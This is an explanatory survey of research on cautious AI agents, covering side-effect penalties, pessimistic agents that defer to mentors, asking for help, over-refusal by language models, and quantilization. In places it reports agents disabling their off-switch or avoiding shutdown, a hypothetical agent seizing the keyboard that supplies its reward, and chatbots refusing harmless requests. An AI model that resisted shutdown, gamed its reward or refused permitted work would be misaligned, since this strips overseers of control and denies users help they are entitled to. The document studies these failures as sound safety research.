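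Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of auxiliary rewards Rᵢ. For each one, Qᵢ(s,a) is how much of that reward the agent could collect if it took action a now and pursued Rᵢ from then on. Write ∅ for doing nothing. The penalty for an action is

Penalty(s,a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s,a) − Qᵢ(s,∅)|,

and the agent maximizes

R(s,a) − λ · Penalty(s,a) / Σ Qᵢ(s,∅).

The fraction is roughly the proportion by which the action changes the agent's ability to achieve other things. The weight λ sets how heavily that change is penalized. The auxiliary rewards can be random numbers assigned to states, because an action such as wedging a crate in a corner interferes with many goals at once. In the crate environment, five random rewards were enough.

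Here too, doing nothing has a penalty of zero by definition. Reaching the goal can incur a large penalty, because the formula doesn't distinguish side effects from the task itself. In these environments the episode ends at the goal, after which the agent can collect no auxiliary reward. Every Qᵢ drops to zero, the fraction equals 1, and a goal worth 1 is worth only 1 − λ after the penalty, or 0.33 at the default λ of 0.67. If λ exceeds 1, the goal has negative value and the agent never ends the episode by reaching it.

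If the agent discounts the future heavily, even walking can incur a penalty, because its auxiliary values depend mostly on its immediate surroundings and any movement changes them. Turner and colleagues got their best results in the crate environment with a discount factor of about 0.996, which makes the agent look far ahead.

They also penalize gains in ability as heavily as losses. Otherwise an agent about to be switched off could hide in the factory without penalty, since staying on only increases what it can achieve. But this also penalizes an agent for becoming more capable when its owner would welcome that.

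Each way of defining "nothing" creates its own odd incentives. An agent that compares the world with its starting state is penalized when a clock's hands move, so it may try to stop them. An agent that compares the world with what would have happened if it had never acted may save a vase from a conveyor belt, collect the reward, and put the vase back to be smashed, as it would have been without the agent. Turner and colleagues therefore compare each action with doing nothing at that moment. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) point out in *SafeLife 1.0* that an agent driving a car might then rate taking its hands off the wheel as the least disruptive action.

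Turner and colleagues tested the method in five tiny grid worlds. Completing the task earned a reward of 1, and the side effect carried a penalty of 2 that the agent could not see.

| Grid world | Side effect to avoid | Standard learner caused it? | Penalized agent caused it? | Penalized agent's task reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Options | Pushing a crate into a corner | Yes | No | 1 |
| Damage | Bumping into a person | Yes | No | 1 |
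| Correction | Disabling the off-switch | Yes | No | 0 |
| Offset | Returning a rescued vase to the belt | No | No | 1 |
| Interference | Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | No | No | 1 |

The zero is the right result, because in that world the agent can reach the goal only by disabling its off-switch. In the crate and person worlds, the standard learner took the shortest way to the goal and scored 1 − 2 = −1 overall, while the penalized agent scored 1, so caution raised the true reward by 2. However, the agent that succeeded in all five worlds could plan nine steps ahead with a perfect model of its surroundings. The version that learned by trial and error disabled the off-switch unless λ was above 1. Each world also has only dozens of states and one side effect to avoid.

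### SafeLife

SafeLife is a much harder test that Wainwright and Eckersley built on Conway's Game of Life. Cells on a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbors they have, and a small disturbance can spread far. The agent earns points for building patterns in marked places or removing red ones, then heads for an exit. It is surrounded by fragile green patterns that carry no reward. The side-effect score measures how much the agent has disturbed these green patterns compared with what would have happened without it.

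Wainwright and Eckersley trained agents with a penalty of λ for every cell that differs from its starting state, leaving out the agent's own goals. The table gives averages over 100 levels, each played ten times with a limit of about 1,000 steps. Performance and side effects are fractions of the maximum possible. For navigation, performance is the share of runs in which the agent reached the exit.

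| Task | λ | Performance | Steps | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 0 | 0.48 | 499 | 0.35 |
| | 1 | 0.42 | 773 | 0.21 |
| | 2 | 0.27 | 978 | 0.13 |
| Remove patterns | 0 | 0.76 | 69 | 0.27 |
| | 1 | 0.70 | 153 | 0.19 |
| | 2 | 0.53 | 562 | 0.10 |
| Build, with random growth nearby | 0 | 0.48 | 867 | 0.27 |
| | 1 | 0.29 | 996 | 0.23 |
| | 1.5 | 0.03 | 1,001 | 0.07 |
| Remove, with random growth nearby | 0 | 0.76 | 131 | 0.28 |
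| | 1 | 0.29 | 998 | 0.10 |
| | 1.5 | 0.01 | 1,001 | 0.01 |
| Navigate to the exit | 0 | 64.0% | 473 | 0.62 |
| | 0.1 | 6.7% | 968 | 0.65 |
| | 0.2 | 3.4% | 980 | 0.75 |

In the static levels, a moderate penalty was a reasonable tradeoff. Compared with the unpenalized agent, the removal agent at λ = 1 did 8% less of its task and caused 30% fewer side effects, but took twice as long. At λ = 2, it took eight times as long. The penalty hurt performance far more when there was random growth nearby. There, the removal agent at λ = 1.5 caused almost no side effects, but only because it did almost nothing.

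Navigation is the worst case, because with the penalty the agent almost never finished and was no safer. The agent was already weak, since it had no memory and easily got caught in loops, and a better one might have coped with the penalty. Still, a low completion rate is not evidence of safety.

Much of the damage came from measuring change against the level's starting state. In levels with random growth, cells change whether or not the agent acts, and the agent is penalized for all of it. Large penalties arrive soon after a level begins, so the agent learns not to finish its current level and start another. The penalty also encourages the agent to put things back. At λ = 0.5, the removal agent's disturbance of the randomly growing yellow patterns rose from 0.09 to 0.91, because destroying their source kept the grid closer to its starting state.

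In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) applied attainable utility preservation to SafeLife, using a single auxiliary reward that a small neural network derived from random exploration. They compared it with the same learning algorithm without the penalty. On an easy building task, the penalized agent caused 27.8% as many side effects as the unpenalized agent and earned slightly more reward. When they added random growth, it earned 111% of the unpenalized agent's reward with 39% of the side effects, and finished in two-thirds of the time. On an easy removal task, it earned about the same reward but avoided only a quarter of the side effects. The exception was a building task with more green cells in the way, where it earned less reward than the unpenalized agent, caused 63% as many side effects, and needed about 780 steps per episode instead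 of 472.

The method consistently earned more reward than a simple penalty on every changed cell, possibly because it only lightly penalizes changes the agent can easily undo. An agent can push a crate aside and later push it back, but the simple penalty treats a moved crate like any other change. However, the simple penalty prevented more side effects on the easy removal task and on the building task with more green cells.

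Wainwright and Eckersley speculated that avoiding side effects must reduce performance. This is right for a perfect optimizer, because subtracting a penalty from the reward can't help it earn more of the original reward. But Turner and colleagues trained imperfect agents, and they suspect that the penalty raised task reward because it happened to guide learning in a useful direction. A stronger optimizer might not get that benefit. Turner and colleagues also tested their agents on the same levels they had trained them on, and results varied with the set of levels.

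Turner and colleagues used a final λ of 0.1, which is on a different scale from the 2019 version because they had dropped the denominator. At 0.5 the agent became more conservative, and at higher values it still stopped moving entirely. The researchers also had to raise the penalty slowly during training, because an agent that faces the full penalty before it has learned its task chooses to do nothing.

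Miret, Majumdar and Wainwright (2020) ran into a similar problem in *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)*, where they trained a second, "safe" agent only to avoid side effects and penalized the main agent for choosing differently from it. With suitable settings, this worked about as well as the simple penalty, and the safe agent could supervise tasks it had not trained on. But policies with few side effects often performed poorly too, because the agent took no significant action. This is unsurprising, since an agent trained only to avoid side effects has no reason to act.

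### Better things to fall back on

Some methods developed since these 2019 and 2020 results keep the caution but change what the agent falls back on. Laidlaw and colleagues penalize departures from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving, so parking on the ramp is penalized too. Ebtekar and Cohen's agent hands control to a mentor when it detects possible danger. The training reference in Lavaland similarly made familiar behavior, rather than stillness, the safe default.

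In *Learning to Be Cautious*, Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2025) let the agent discover a fallback. In their simplest task, the agent sees a handwritten digit and chooses among eleven actions. Picking the matching digit earns 1, picking a wrong digit earns 0, and the eleventh action always earns 0.25. The agent then sees pictures of shoes or letters. An ordinary learner, which trusts its single best guess about the reward, took the eleventh action less than 2% of the time when it saw clothing.

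The cautious agent trains many neural networks to predict the reward. Their predictions agree on digits and tend to differ on shoes, though they all predict a reward of 0.25 for the eleventh action. The agent repeatedly samples N of these networks and improves its policy against the average of the k most pessimistic. It learned to act cautiously in every task tested, including a small driving world where caution requires several steps of planning, and it became more cautious as k/N shrank.

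This setup largely avoids the arbitrary zero. The agent has seen actual reward numbers, so its networks assign similar absolute values to familiar actions, whereas a robot that infers rewards from a designer's proxy knows only how behaviors compare. But if switching off had been the only action with a reliable value, the same method would presumably have taught the agent to switch off. Mohammedalamen and colleagues define no reward for the unfamiliar situations and judge behavior there by whether it looks cautious. Like the Lavaland experiments, theirs don't measure how much capability the agent loses by being cautious.

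### Refusals by language models

For a language model, the equivalent of doing nothing is refusing a request. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) defines over-refusal as denying a query that sounds harmful but is benign.

Chatbots over-refuse because of how they are trained. Developers train them to turn down dangerous requests, and they also learn to turn down some harmless ones that look similar. They don't compare plausible rewards and choose the answer with the best minimum, as a worst-case planner would, so we can't use over-refusal figures to estimate how much such a planner would lose. The figures also count requests rather than true reward, so an unanswered trivia question weighs as much as an unanswered medical one. They are of little use for studying agents that abandon a long task halfway, which would require a measure of unfinished work. They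 can still show that a safe default may spread to cases where it protects nobody.

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, looked for this in 21 models with downloadable weights, most of them small and at least a generation old. Other language models judged whether each response was a refusal, a safe answer or a harmful one. The table shows results for five of the models on OR-Bench, a set of borderline prompts.

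| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Toxic prompts answered harmfully |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Across all 21 models, the two rates had almost no correlation (r = −0.03). Llama was no safer than Qwen by this measure, though it refused fourteen times as many harmless prompts, including a request for help creating a website for debatable content with a focus on freedom of speech. Airavata refused two in five harmless prompts and still often answered toxic ones harmfully, much as the navigation agent in SafeLife lost most of its performance without causing fewer side effects.

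The habit seems to come from how developers finish a model's training. Al Hasan and Biswas found that refusal rates varied less within a model family than between families, even across sizes and generations. They compared only a few generations of each family, and the difference in refusal rates fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07).

Current frontier assistants do much better on the older over-refusal tests. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tested six commercial models on thousands of harmless prompts in August 2026 and found that they now answer nearly everything in the classic test sets. Users can also lose an answer without the model refusing, because providers run separate classifiers that screen conversations for dangerous content. Jordan counted blocks by these classifiers separately from the models' own refusals,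 and retraining the model would not remove them.

When the model itself is at fault, developers can change how refusals are rewarded. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) trains models on harmless prompts with the average of two scores, one from a reward model that favors helpful answers and one from a language model that checks for refusals. Declining a harmless request then lowers the model's reward, just as the training reference in the orchard made staying at the gate a loss.

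## Can asking for help recover what caution gives up?

An agent that can ask for help can find out what an unfamiliar state is worth before deciding whether to enter it, instead of avoiding it for good. The new cell in the earlier example is worth −10, 0 or +10 with equal probability. If a supervisor tells the robot the cell's true value first, the robot enters only when that value is +10. Asking is therefore worth (0 + 0 + 10)/3 = 3.33 on average, minus the value of the supervisor's time and the loss from any delay.

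The same calculation works for the other versions of the cell.

| Possible values of the cell | Never enter | Always enter | Ask first, before the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10, 0, +10 | 0 | 0 | 3.33 |
| −10, 0, +40 | 0 | 10 | 13.33 |
| −10, 0, +1,000 | 0 | 330 | 333.33 |
| −7, +3, +13 (a shortcut that saves 3) | 0 | 3 | 5.33 |

Help is worth more to a worst-case planner than to a robot that maximizes expected reward. The robot that maximizes expected reward would enter the +40 cell without asking, so an answer only saves it from the bad cells, which is worth 3.33. The worst-case planner would stay out without an answer, so getting one is worth 13.33.

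However, a planner that also uses the worst case to decide whether to ask will never ask a question that carries a penalty. If the cell turns out to be worth −10 or 0, the robot loses a little reward by asking and stays out anyway. Asking therefore has a worse worst case than staying out without asking, which guarantees 0. A cautious agent needs a separate rule for when to ask.

### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

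Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter gave their pessimistic agent such a rule. The agent has a countable list of world models. Each model uses the history of actions, observations and rewards to give probabilities for the next observation and reward, so the agent treats uncertainty about its reward as part of its uncertainty about the world. It starts with a prior probability for each model and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule.

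A number β between 0 and 1 sets the agent's pessimism. At every step, the agent goes down its list from the most probable model to the least, and stops once the models it has taken have a total probability above β. Call this set M(β). The agent then finds the policy

π(β) = argmax over π of [ min over ν in M(β) of V(π, ν) ],

where V(π, ν) is the expected discounted reward of policy π if model ν is right, on a scale from 0 to 1.

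Ignoring the least probable models makes a big difference in Case C of the three-route example. There the new route has a 10% chance of being worth −20, and the known route a 1% chance of being worth −1. If the risks are independent, the four combinations have probabilities of 89.1%, 9.9%, 0.9% and 0.1%. At β = 0.85 the agent considers only the first and takes the new route, so its caution costs nothing. At β = 0.95 it also considers the second and takes the known route, which costs about 1. At β = 0.995 it considers the third as well, and idles at a cost of 7. (The rewards would need rescaling to fit between 0 and 1, but the choices would be the same.)

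To decide whether to hand a decision to the mentor, the agent draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs. It calculates X, the value of acting like that mentor in that world, and Y, the pessimistic value of its own best policy. It also draws a positive random number Z, for example between 0 and 2. The mentor chooses the action if

X > Y + Z, or if Y = 0.

The agent compares X, what the mentor might plausibly achieve, with Y, what the agent can nearly guarantee on its own. If X is 0.8 and Y is 0.2, the agent defers to the mentor with probability 30%. If X is no higher than Y, it acts for itself unless Y is 0. Because it does not assume the worst about the mentor, it will ask for help even though a pure worst-case planner would not.

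### Three guarantees

Cohen and Hutter assume that the true environment and the mentor's true policy are both on the agent's lists, and that the rewards the agent actually receives always exceed some small positive number. They do not assume that mistakes are reversible or that the agent ever sees the same situation twice.

They prove that, with probability 1, the value of the agent's own policy eventually comes arbitrarily close to that of the mentor's or exceeds it, and that the probability of deferring to the mentor goes to zero. The agent could still ask infinitely many times, although Rohin Shah writes in his summary of the work that it asks only a finite number of times. For example, an agent that deferred with probability 1/t at step t would ask about 14 times in its first million steps but would never stop asking.

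The safety result concerns any event E that has not happened yet. Let μ(E) be a world model that matches the true one until E happens and then gives zero reward forever, and let w be its prior probability. The chance that the agent itself ever causes E for the first time is at most

(1 − β) / w.

Either the mentor causes E first or, most likely, E never happens. The agent's list has to include μ(E), which requires E to be simple enough to recognize. The designers therefore need an upper limit on how complex a disaster would be to recognize, but they don't need to define the disaster.

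In the proof, as with Ebtekar and Cohen's agent, nothing the agent observes before E can lower the probability of μ(E) relative to that of the true model. The true model's probability rarely falls far below its starting point, so the probability of μ(E) rarely does either. The models outside M(β) have a total probability below 1 − β, so μ(E) must be in the set whenever its probability is above 1 − β. Any policy that causes E at once then has a pessimistic value of zero. The agent chooses another policy or, if they all have a pessimistic value of zero, calls the mentor.

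The result requires a very high β. Suppose w is one in a million and the designers want at most a 1% chance that the agent causes E. Then β must be at least 99.999999%. At β = 95%, the formula gives an upper limit of 50,000 on that chance, which rules nothing out because a probability can't exceed 1. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone for a long time first, which would raise the probability of the true model and, with it, that of μ(E).

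The guarantee also covers only actions that cause E immediately. Taking an action that will probably cause E years later can be treated as a separate event, but that event may be much harder to recognize and so require an even higher β.

### Would a safe agent be useful?

A program that imitates the mentor should also match the mentor's performance. Cohen and Hutter accept that the case for their agent over an imitator depends on the agent outperforming some mentors. They prove this only for a toy example, in which the mentor flips a coin to choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth 0.5, averaging 0.75. In the long run, the agent picks the better action more than half the time, whatever the value of β.

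The paper's argument for realistic cases is informal. An agent with β = 99% should be able to exploit any pattern it is more than 99% sure of, and people very often miss patterns that their own observations support that strongly. This is plausible, but the calculation above required a β much closer to 1, and fewer patterns would meet that threshold.

Cohen, writing on the Alignment Forum as michaelcohen, is more doubtful about how useful the agent would be at a level of pessimism where people could be confident of its safety. A higher β makes the agent less likely to surpass a human, and the agent needs more observations before it starts to act for itself. No one can run the agent except with a very simple list of models. A practical version would have to replace exact Bayesian reasoning with ordinary machine learning, which might lose the safety guarantee. Cohen's one idea for such a version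 is to train an adversary to look for a simple world model that fits the past but makes the agent's plan look bad.

In a comment on Cohen's post, Shah sympathizes with the aim and thinks people underrate the point that AI systems could avoid an existential catastrophe simply by not doing drastic things in new situations. But at a β high enough for confidence, the agent might always defer to the mentor and be useless. The proof that deferring fades away doesn't rule this out, because it puts no limit on how long that takes. Cohen and Hutter explain that no general limit on lost reward is possible in environments that may contain traps.

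A lower β may be enough to prevent some kinds of reward hacking. Suppose a person types the agent's reward into a computer. In one world model the reward depends on how satisfied the person is, and in another it depends only on which keys are pressed. Both models fit the past equally well. An ordinary Bayesian agent would gain from trying to seize the keyboard, if only to find out which model is right. A pessimistic agent that considers both models gives this plan the low value it would have if the reward depended on satisfaction. Cohen expects that preventing this kind of hacking would take a much lower β than ruling out an event like the imminent death of everyone. Cohen and Hutter present the argument as motivation and do not claim to have settled the matter.

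*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) tested a similar form of pessimism without a mentor. An agent chooses among ten actions for up to 25 steps and has to learn their rewards. If a reward exceeds a threshold, an explosion ends the episode. This represents cases where profit conflicts with safety. A guardrail blocks an action if any sufficiently plausible theory gives it too high a chance of causing an explosion.

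When the guardrail considered a very wide range of theories, it blocked almost every action, so there were few explosions but also little reward. When it considered very few, it seldom blocked anything and explosions were common. In between, it performed about as well as a guardrail that averaged over the theories, sometimes doing worse on both reward and explosions and sometimes better on both. If the guardrail blocked all ten actions, the episode ended, because the agent had nobody to ask. Bengio and colleagues list limiting such overcaution as an open problem and suggest a mentor as a plausible remedy.

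### How many questions does it take?

Cohen and Hutter's proofs do not give the number of questions the agent will ask. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) derive a limit on this number in a simpler setting that needs no Bayesian inference. At each of T steps, the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. Each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the product of these chances is the probability of surviving all T steps. The agent never observes the chances, since in real life people see only whether a catastrophe happened.

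The regret here is the mentor's probability of survival minus the agent's. Plaut and colleagues want both the regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help to approach zero as T grows. This is a strict standard because small risks add up. Bengio and colleagues calculate that an agent that takes a 10% risk at every step has about a 93% chance of disaster within 25 steps.

The agent can learn from the mentor only if advice carries over from one situation to similar ones. Plaut and colleagues call this assumption local generalization. If π(x) is the mentor's action in situation x, and μ(x, a) is the chance that action a avoids catastrophe there, then

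|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖.

Reusing advice from situation x′ in situation x therefore changes the chance of survival by at most a constant L times the distance between the two situations.

Being able to ask a safe mentor for help does not always prevent catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues prove that for any agent whose share of steps spent asking for help goes to zero, there are environments where the mentor is perfectly safe but the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. They divide the situations into many small sections, each with its own safe action. In sections where the agent has never asked, it can only guess, and a fixed share of its guesses are wrong. Each wrong guess is only slightly dangerous because the sections are small, but the agent makes so many that catastrophe becomes nearly certain.

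The problem becomes solvable if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of policies that is simple enough to learn by standard methods. The agent keeps a weight on each candidate policy, asks the mentor for help at random times, and shifts weight away from policies that disagree with the answers. Before taking an action, it also asks for help if the situation is too far from every earlier one in which it asked and the mentor took that action. The random questions limit the number of mistakes, and asking in unfamiliar situations limits how dangerous each mistake can be.

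If describing a situation takes n numbers, the regret shrinks at least as fast as T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of questions grows no faster than T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

A useful agent has to earn reward as well as avoid catastrophe. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends the method to agents that must do both in a world where actions have lasting effects. It illustrates the difficulty with a choice between two actions, one of which leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Without help, an agent cannot tell which is which.

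Their measure compares the agent's reward with that of a mentor who starts from the same place, so an agent that makes the wrong choice falls behind at every later step. Cohen and Hutter instead compare the agent's policy with the mentor's from wherever the agent currently is. After the wrong choice, their performance guarantee would hold trivially, because the mentor could do no better from there. They have to rely on the separate safety result to show that the agent avoids such traps.

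In the extended method, the lost reward and the number of questions both grow no faster than T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), again leaving out constants and logarithms. The table shows the largest share of steps that could be questions under this formula if the constants are 1.

| Numbers needed to describe a situation | Over a million steps | Over a billion steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2% | 0.6% |
| 10 | 53% | 39% |
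| 100 | 93% | 90% |

With 10 numbers, the share would fall to 1% only after 10^44 steps. These are worst-case upper limits, and an agent in an ordinary environment might ask far less often. But the guarantees are of very little use to a busy supervisor, and Plaut and colleagues describe them as only barely sublinear when n is large. The agent has to ask so often because it starts with no data and needs advice from every region of the space of situations. The researchers expect that an initial set of examples would help a lot.

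The agent also does not learn to surpass its mentor, because it ignores rewards and only tries to act as the mentor would. According to Plaut and colleagues, an agent that Kosoy described in 2019 can approach the best possible reward even with an imperfect mentor, as long as the mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one. But this agent needs finite sets of states and hypotheses, and the limit on its losses grows with the number of states.

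### Knowing when to ask

Plaut and colleagues assume that the agent can measure perfectly how far a situation is from the ones it knows. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested imperfect detectors in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which it earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right of the level, so the agent learned to run right and ignore the coin. In the test levels, the coin could be anywhere. The agent could ask an expert for its next move. The expert was a second agent trained on levels like these.

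An agent that asked for help when it was unsure of its next action always reached the coin more often than one that never asked, even when it asked very rarely. But it mostly asked after reaching the wall on the right, when it had already passed the coin. Asking at random moments worked significantly better, and about as well as asking when a detector flagged unusual images or unusual activity inside the agent's network.

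This is probably because the agent's network had no internal representation of the coin. To see how well an agent could do, Trinh and colleagues trained rules for when to ask for help on the test levels themselves, which would be impossible in most real applications. These rules did far better than all the other methods. With a rule that used the screen image, the agent asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was in view and never when it was not. With a rule that used only the agent's internal activity, it asked 6.1% of the time when the coin was in view and 13.4% when it was not, mostly near ledges, where a good jump often leads to the coin.

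An agent can't ask about a difference it doesn't represent, just as the robot in Lavaland couldn't avoid lava that its classifier had labeled as grass. Asking at random avoids this problem in CoinRun, where the agent makes many moves before it passes the coin and early advice can put it on the right path. Random questions would help much less with a single fatal decision, because an agent that asks at random 10% of the time would make that decision without help 90% of the time.

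### Asking about the reward

An agent can also ask about the reward itself, which reduces the uncertainty that makes it cautious. Liampas (2023), in *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, tried this in 12-by-12 grid worlds. The robot starts with no information about which of many possible rewards is the true one. It presents a small set of candidates, and a person picks the one that would lead to the best behavior. The robot updates its beliefs by the same reasoning Hadfield-Menell and colleagues applied to Alice's proxy, and chooses the questions it expects to be most informative.

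In an earlier method, active inverse reward design, all the questions were about a single training environment. Liampas's robot collects environments it encounters during deployment into a batch and asks the same question about each one. In the meantime, it plans cautiously, using either the lowest of 10 or 100 sampled rewards for each cell or the average reward minus a penalty for variance.

| Method | Environments per question | Questions | Answers a person has to give |
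|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier method | 1 | About 50 | About 50 |
| Four batches, up to five questions each | 5 | 6 | 30 |
| Eleven batches, one question each | 5 | 3 | 15 |
| Four larger batches, up to three questions each | 10 | 1 | 10 |

The last three versions found the true reward exactly after the number of questions shown. The earlier method only came close, because a single environment did not reveal enough. The number of answers is a fairer measure of the person's effort than the number of questions, since each question requires a separate answer for each environment. Liampas also tried a single answer for the whole batch, but the robot's beliefs never settled on one reward.

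While the robot was still uncertain, the cautious planner earned much less true reward than a planner that maximized the expected reward. The cautious planner tended to stay near its starting point, a problem Liampas calls "blindness to success". The gap disappeared abruptly once the answers had almost determined the true reward. Of the cautious rules, a light penalty on variance gave the best balance and reached the best policy soonest.

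In a further test, each new batch contained features the robot had not seen before, just as Alice's training maps had no lava. The robot needed about 40 answers to reach the best reward with either planner. When it was very uncertain, caution roughly halved the variance of its reward. In these experiments, asking questions therefore recovered the reward that caution gave up, and the robot needed caution only until it had the answers. It is harder to judge whether the temporary loss of reward was worthwhile, because Liampas measured variance and not how often the robot did something harmful.

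Agents that learn from human judgments of their behavior may also have to enter an unsafe state before a person can tell them it is unsafe. DeepMind (2019) addressed this with a method in which the agent asks the user about hypothetical behavior, so a robot can learn that ditches are unsafe without driving into one.

### What the supervisor's time costs

The value of a question depends on how often the answer changes what the robot does. Suppose that 98 out of 100 unfamiliar cells are worth 0, one is worth −10 and one is worth +10. Asking about a cell is then worth only 0.1 on average to a robot that would otherwise avoid it. If each question reduces its reward by 1, a robot that asks about every new cell loses an average of 0.9 per question and would do better to avoid them all. A robot that treats harmless novelties such as blue doors as unfamiliar has the same problem, and most of its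 questions will waste the supervisor's time.

Trinh and colleagues did not include a penalty for asking for help in their agent's reward, because how serious harm is relative to the burden of asking differs so much between applications. Instead, they reported performance at every rate of asking. This allows a fair comparison between methods, but a designer still has to decide how many questions are worth asking to avoid a mistake. The guarantees of Plaut and colleagues also treat lost reward and the number of questions as separate quantities.

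### When the supervisor cannot judge the plan

A supervisor may also give the wrong answer. Suppose that the supervisor mistakes a good cell for a bad one, or a bad one for a good one, with probability e. Asking about the original cell is then worth

(10/3) · (1 − 2e),

before the price. This is 2.67 if the supervisor is wrong 10% of the time, and nothing if the supervisor is only guessing. Errors matter more when the bad outcome is severe. If the bad cell is worth −100, asking is worth (10 − 110e)/3, which is negative when the supervisor is wrong more than about 9% of the time. A robot that follows the answers would then do worse than one that always stays out.

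The experiments largely avoid this problem. Trinh and colleagues used an expert that had trained on the right kind of levels, and Liampas used a program that knew the true reward. Liampas points out that a real person does not have the true reward written down and would find it very difficult to judge a candidate reward from its list of weights. Showing the person the route each candidate leads to would make the question easier, provided they can tell a good route from a bad one.

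A person asked to approve a capable agent's plans may not be able to tell which ones are dangerous. Cohen and Hutter note that people might trust a mentor never to cause a certain disaster by accident, simply because causing it takes a complicated series of actions. The same mentor might not recognize that series of actions when the agent is about to carry it out. In Cohen and Hutter's design, the mentor never has to approve the agent's plans and chooses an action only when the agent defers.

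This requires less of the mentor but gives the agent less information. A mentor who doesn't know what the new cell contains will probably drive around it. The robot then learns that the mentor goes around the cell, but it still has no evidence about whether the cell is worth −10 or +10.

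## How does quantilization compare with maximizing, imitating and planning for the worst?

A mentor's habits can help an agent even when the mentor cannot judge the agent's plans. If people have done a job thousands of times without disaster, their usual ways of doing it are probably safe, even if the designer left something out of the proxy reward. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), built a decision rule on this idea and called it quantilization. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of an agent whose goal is to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash. Human traders almost never crash the market, and a quantilizer would trade the way they do on their better days.

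### How a quantilizer chooses

A quantilizer needs a base distribution D, which gives the probability of each action under a trusted source such as human traders. It ranks the actions by proxy reward and keeps the best ones until their probabilities under D add up to q. It then picks one of these at random, in proportion to D. The probability that it takes action a is therefore

Q(a) = D(a)/q

if a is above the cutoff, and 0 if a is below it. An action right at the cutoff gets whatever probability is left over. At q = 1 the agent simply imitates the base distribution. As q shrinks toward 0, it becomes a maximizer that can choose only among actions the base distribution includes.

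No action is ever more than 1/q times as likely as it was under D, and this limits harms that nobody thought of. Let c(a) be the hidden harm of action a, meaning the amount by which the proxy overrates it, and assume for now that the proxy never underrates anything. Multiplying each action's harm by its probability and adding up gives

Σ Q(a)·c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ D(a)·c(a).

Suppose that one action in 10,000 does 1,000 units of harm and the rest do none. Sampling from the base distribution then causes 0.1 units of harm on average. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 causes 10 on average if the harmful action is in the top 1%, and none otherwise. A maximizer causes 1,000 if the harmful action ranks first, which is a real danger because overrated actions tend to rank high.

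The designer only needs to know that actions drawn from the base distribution do little harm on average, and to be willing to accept up to 1/q times that average. They don't need to know which actions are harmful or why.

### Why no other rule has a better guarantee

Taylor also proved that no other rule gets more proxy reward for the same limit on hidden harm. Carey (2019) gives a slightly more general proof in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* Let t be the largest factor by which a decision rule raises any action's probability above its probability under D. If the designer knows only that hidden harm averages k under D, all of that harm might come from the action that the rule made t times as likely, and the rule would then do t·k of harm on average. For a given k, the guarantee on harm therefore depends only on t.

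Once the designer has chosen t = 1/q, the rule that gets the most proxy reward is a quantilizer. It gives the best-scoring action its maximum probability, D(a)/q, then does the same for the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1. A rule that takes actions D never takes has no guarantee, because D's average harm doesn't include harm from those actions.

Simpler mixtures of imitation and maximizing do much worse. Suppose an agent imitates people 90% of the time and takes the best-scoring action the other 10%, and people take that action one time in 10,000. The mixture makes the action about 1,000 times likelier, so with k = 0.1 the hidden harm could reach 100. A quantilizer with the same limit on harm could choose from the top 0.1% every time. Carey points out that the possible harm is unlimited if actions form a continuum and the agent picks the single action with the best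 weighted sum of proxy reward and resemblance to people. This is because any one action then has probability zero under D.

A quantilizer is a kind of worst-case planner. It gets the best result it can under the worst arrangement of hidden harm consistent with D's average harm, but it needs randomness to do this. Suppose there are 10,000 equally common actions, one of which does 1,000 units of harm, and nobody knows which. Any single action could be the harmful one, so a worst-case planner that has to commit to one action will probably do nothing. Choosing at random among the 100 best actions does at most 10 units of harm on average, whichever action is harmful.

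### Hidden benefits can spoil the guarantee

The proxy may also underrate some actions. Carey therefore defines a hidden reward as the true reward minus the proxy reward, and assumes that it averages at least −k under the base distribution. The rule with the best guarantee depends on how far the hidden reward can rise above zero and how far it can fall below.

| Hidden reward of any action | Rule with the best guarantee | Guaranteed average true reward |
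|---|---|---|
| Never above c | Quantilizer | Its proxy reward − k/q − c(1−q)/q |
| Never below −c | Maximizer or imitator | The larger of (highest proxy reward − c) and (base distribution's proxy reward − k) |
| No limit either way | Imitator | Base distribution's proxy reward − k |

Hidden benefits weaken the quantilizer's guarantee because they can offset hidden harms in the base distribution's average. Suppose 99 actions in 100 have a hidden benefit of 1 and the remaining action has a hidden harm of 99, so the average is zero. If the harmful action ranks first on the proxy, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 takes it every time and loses 99.

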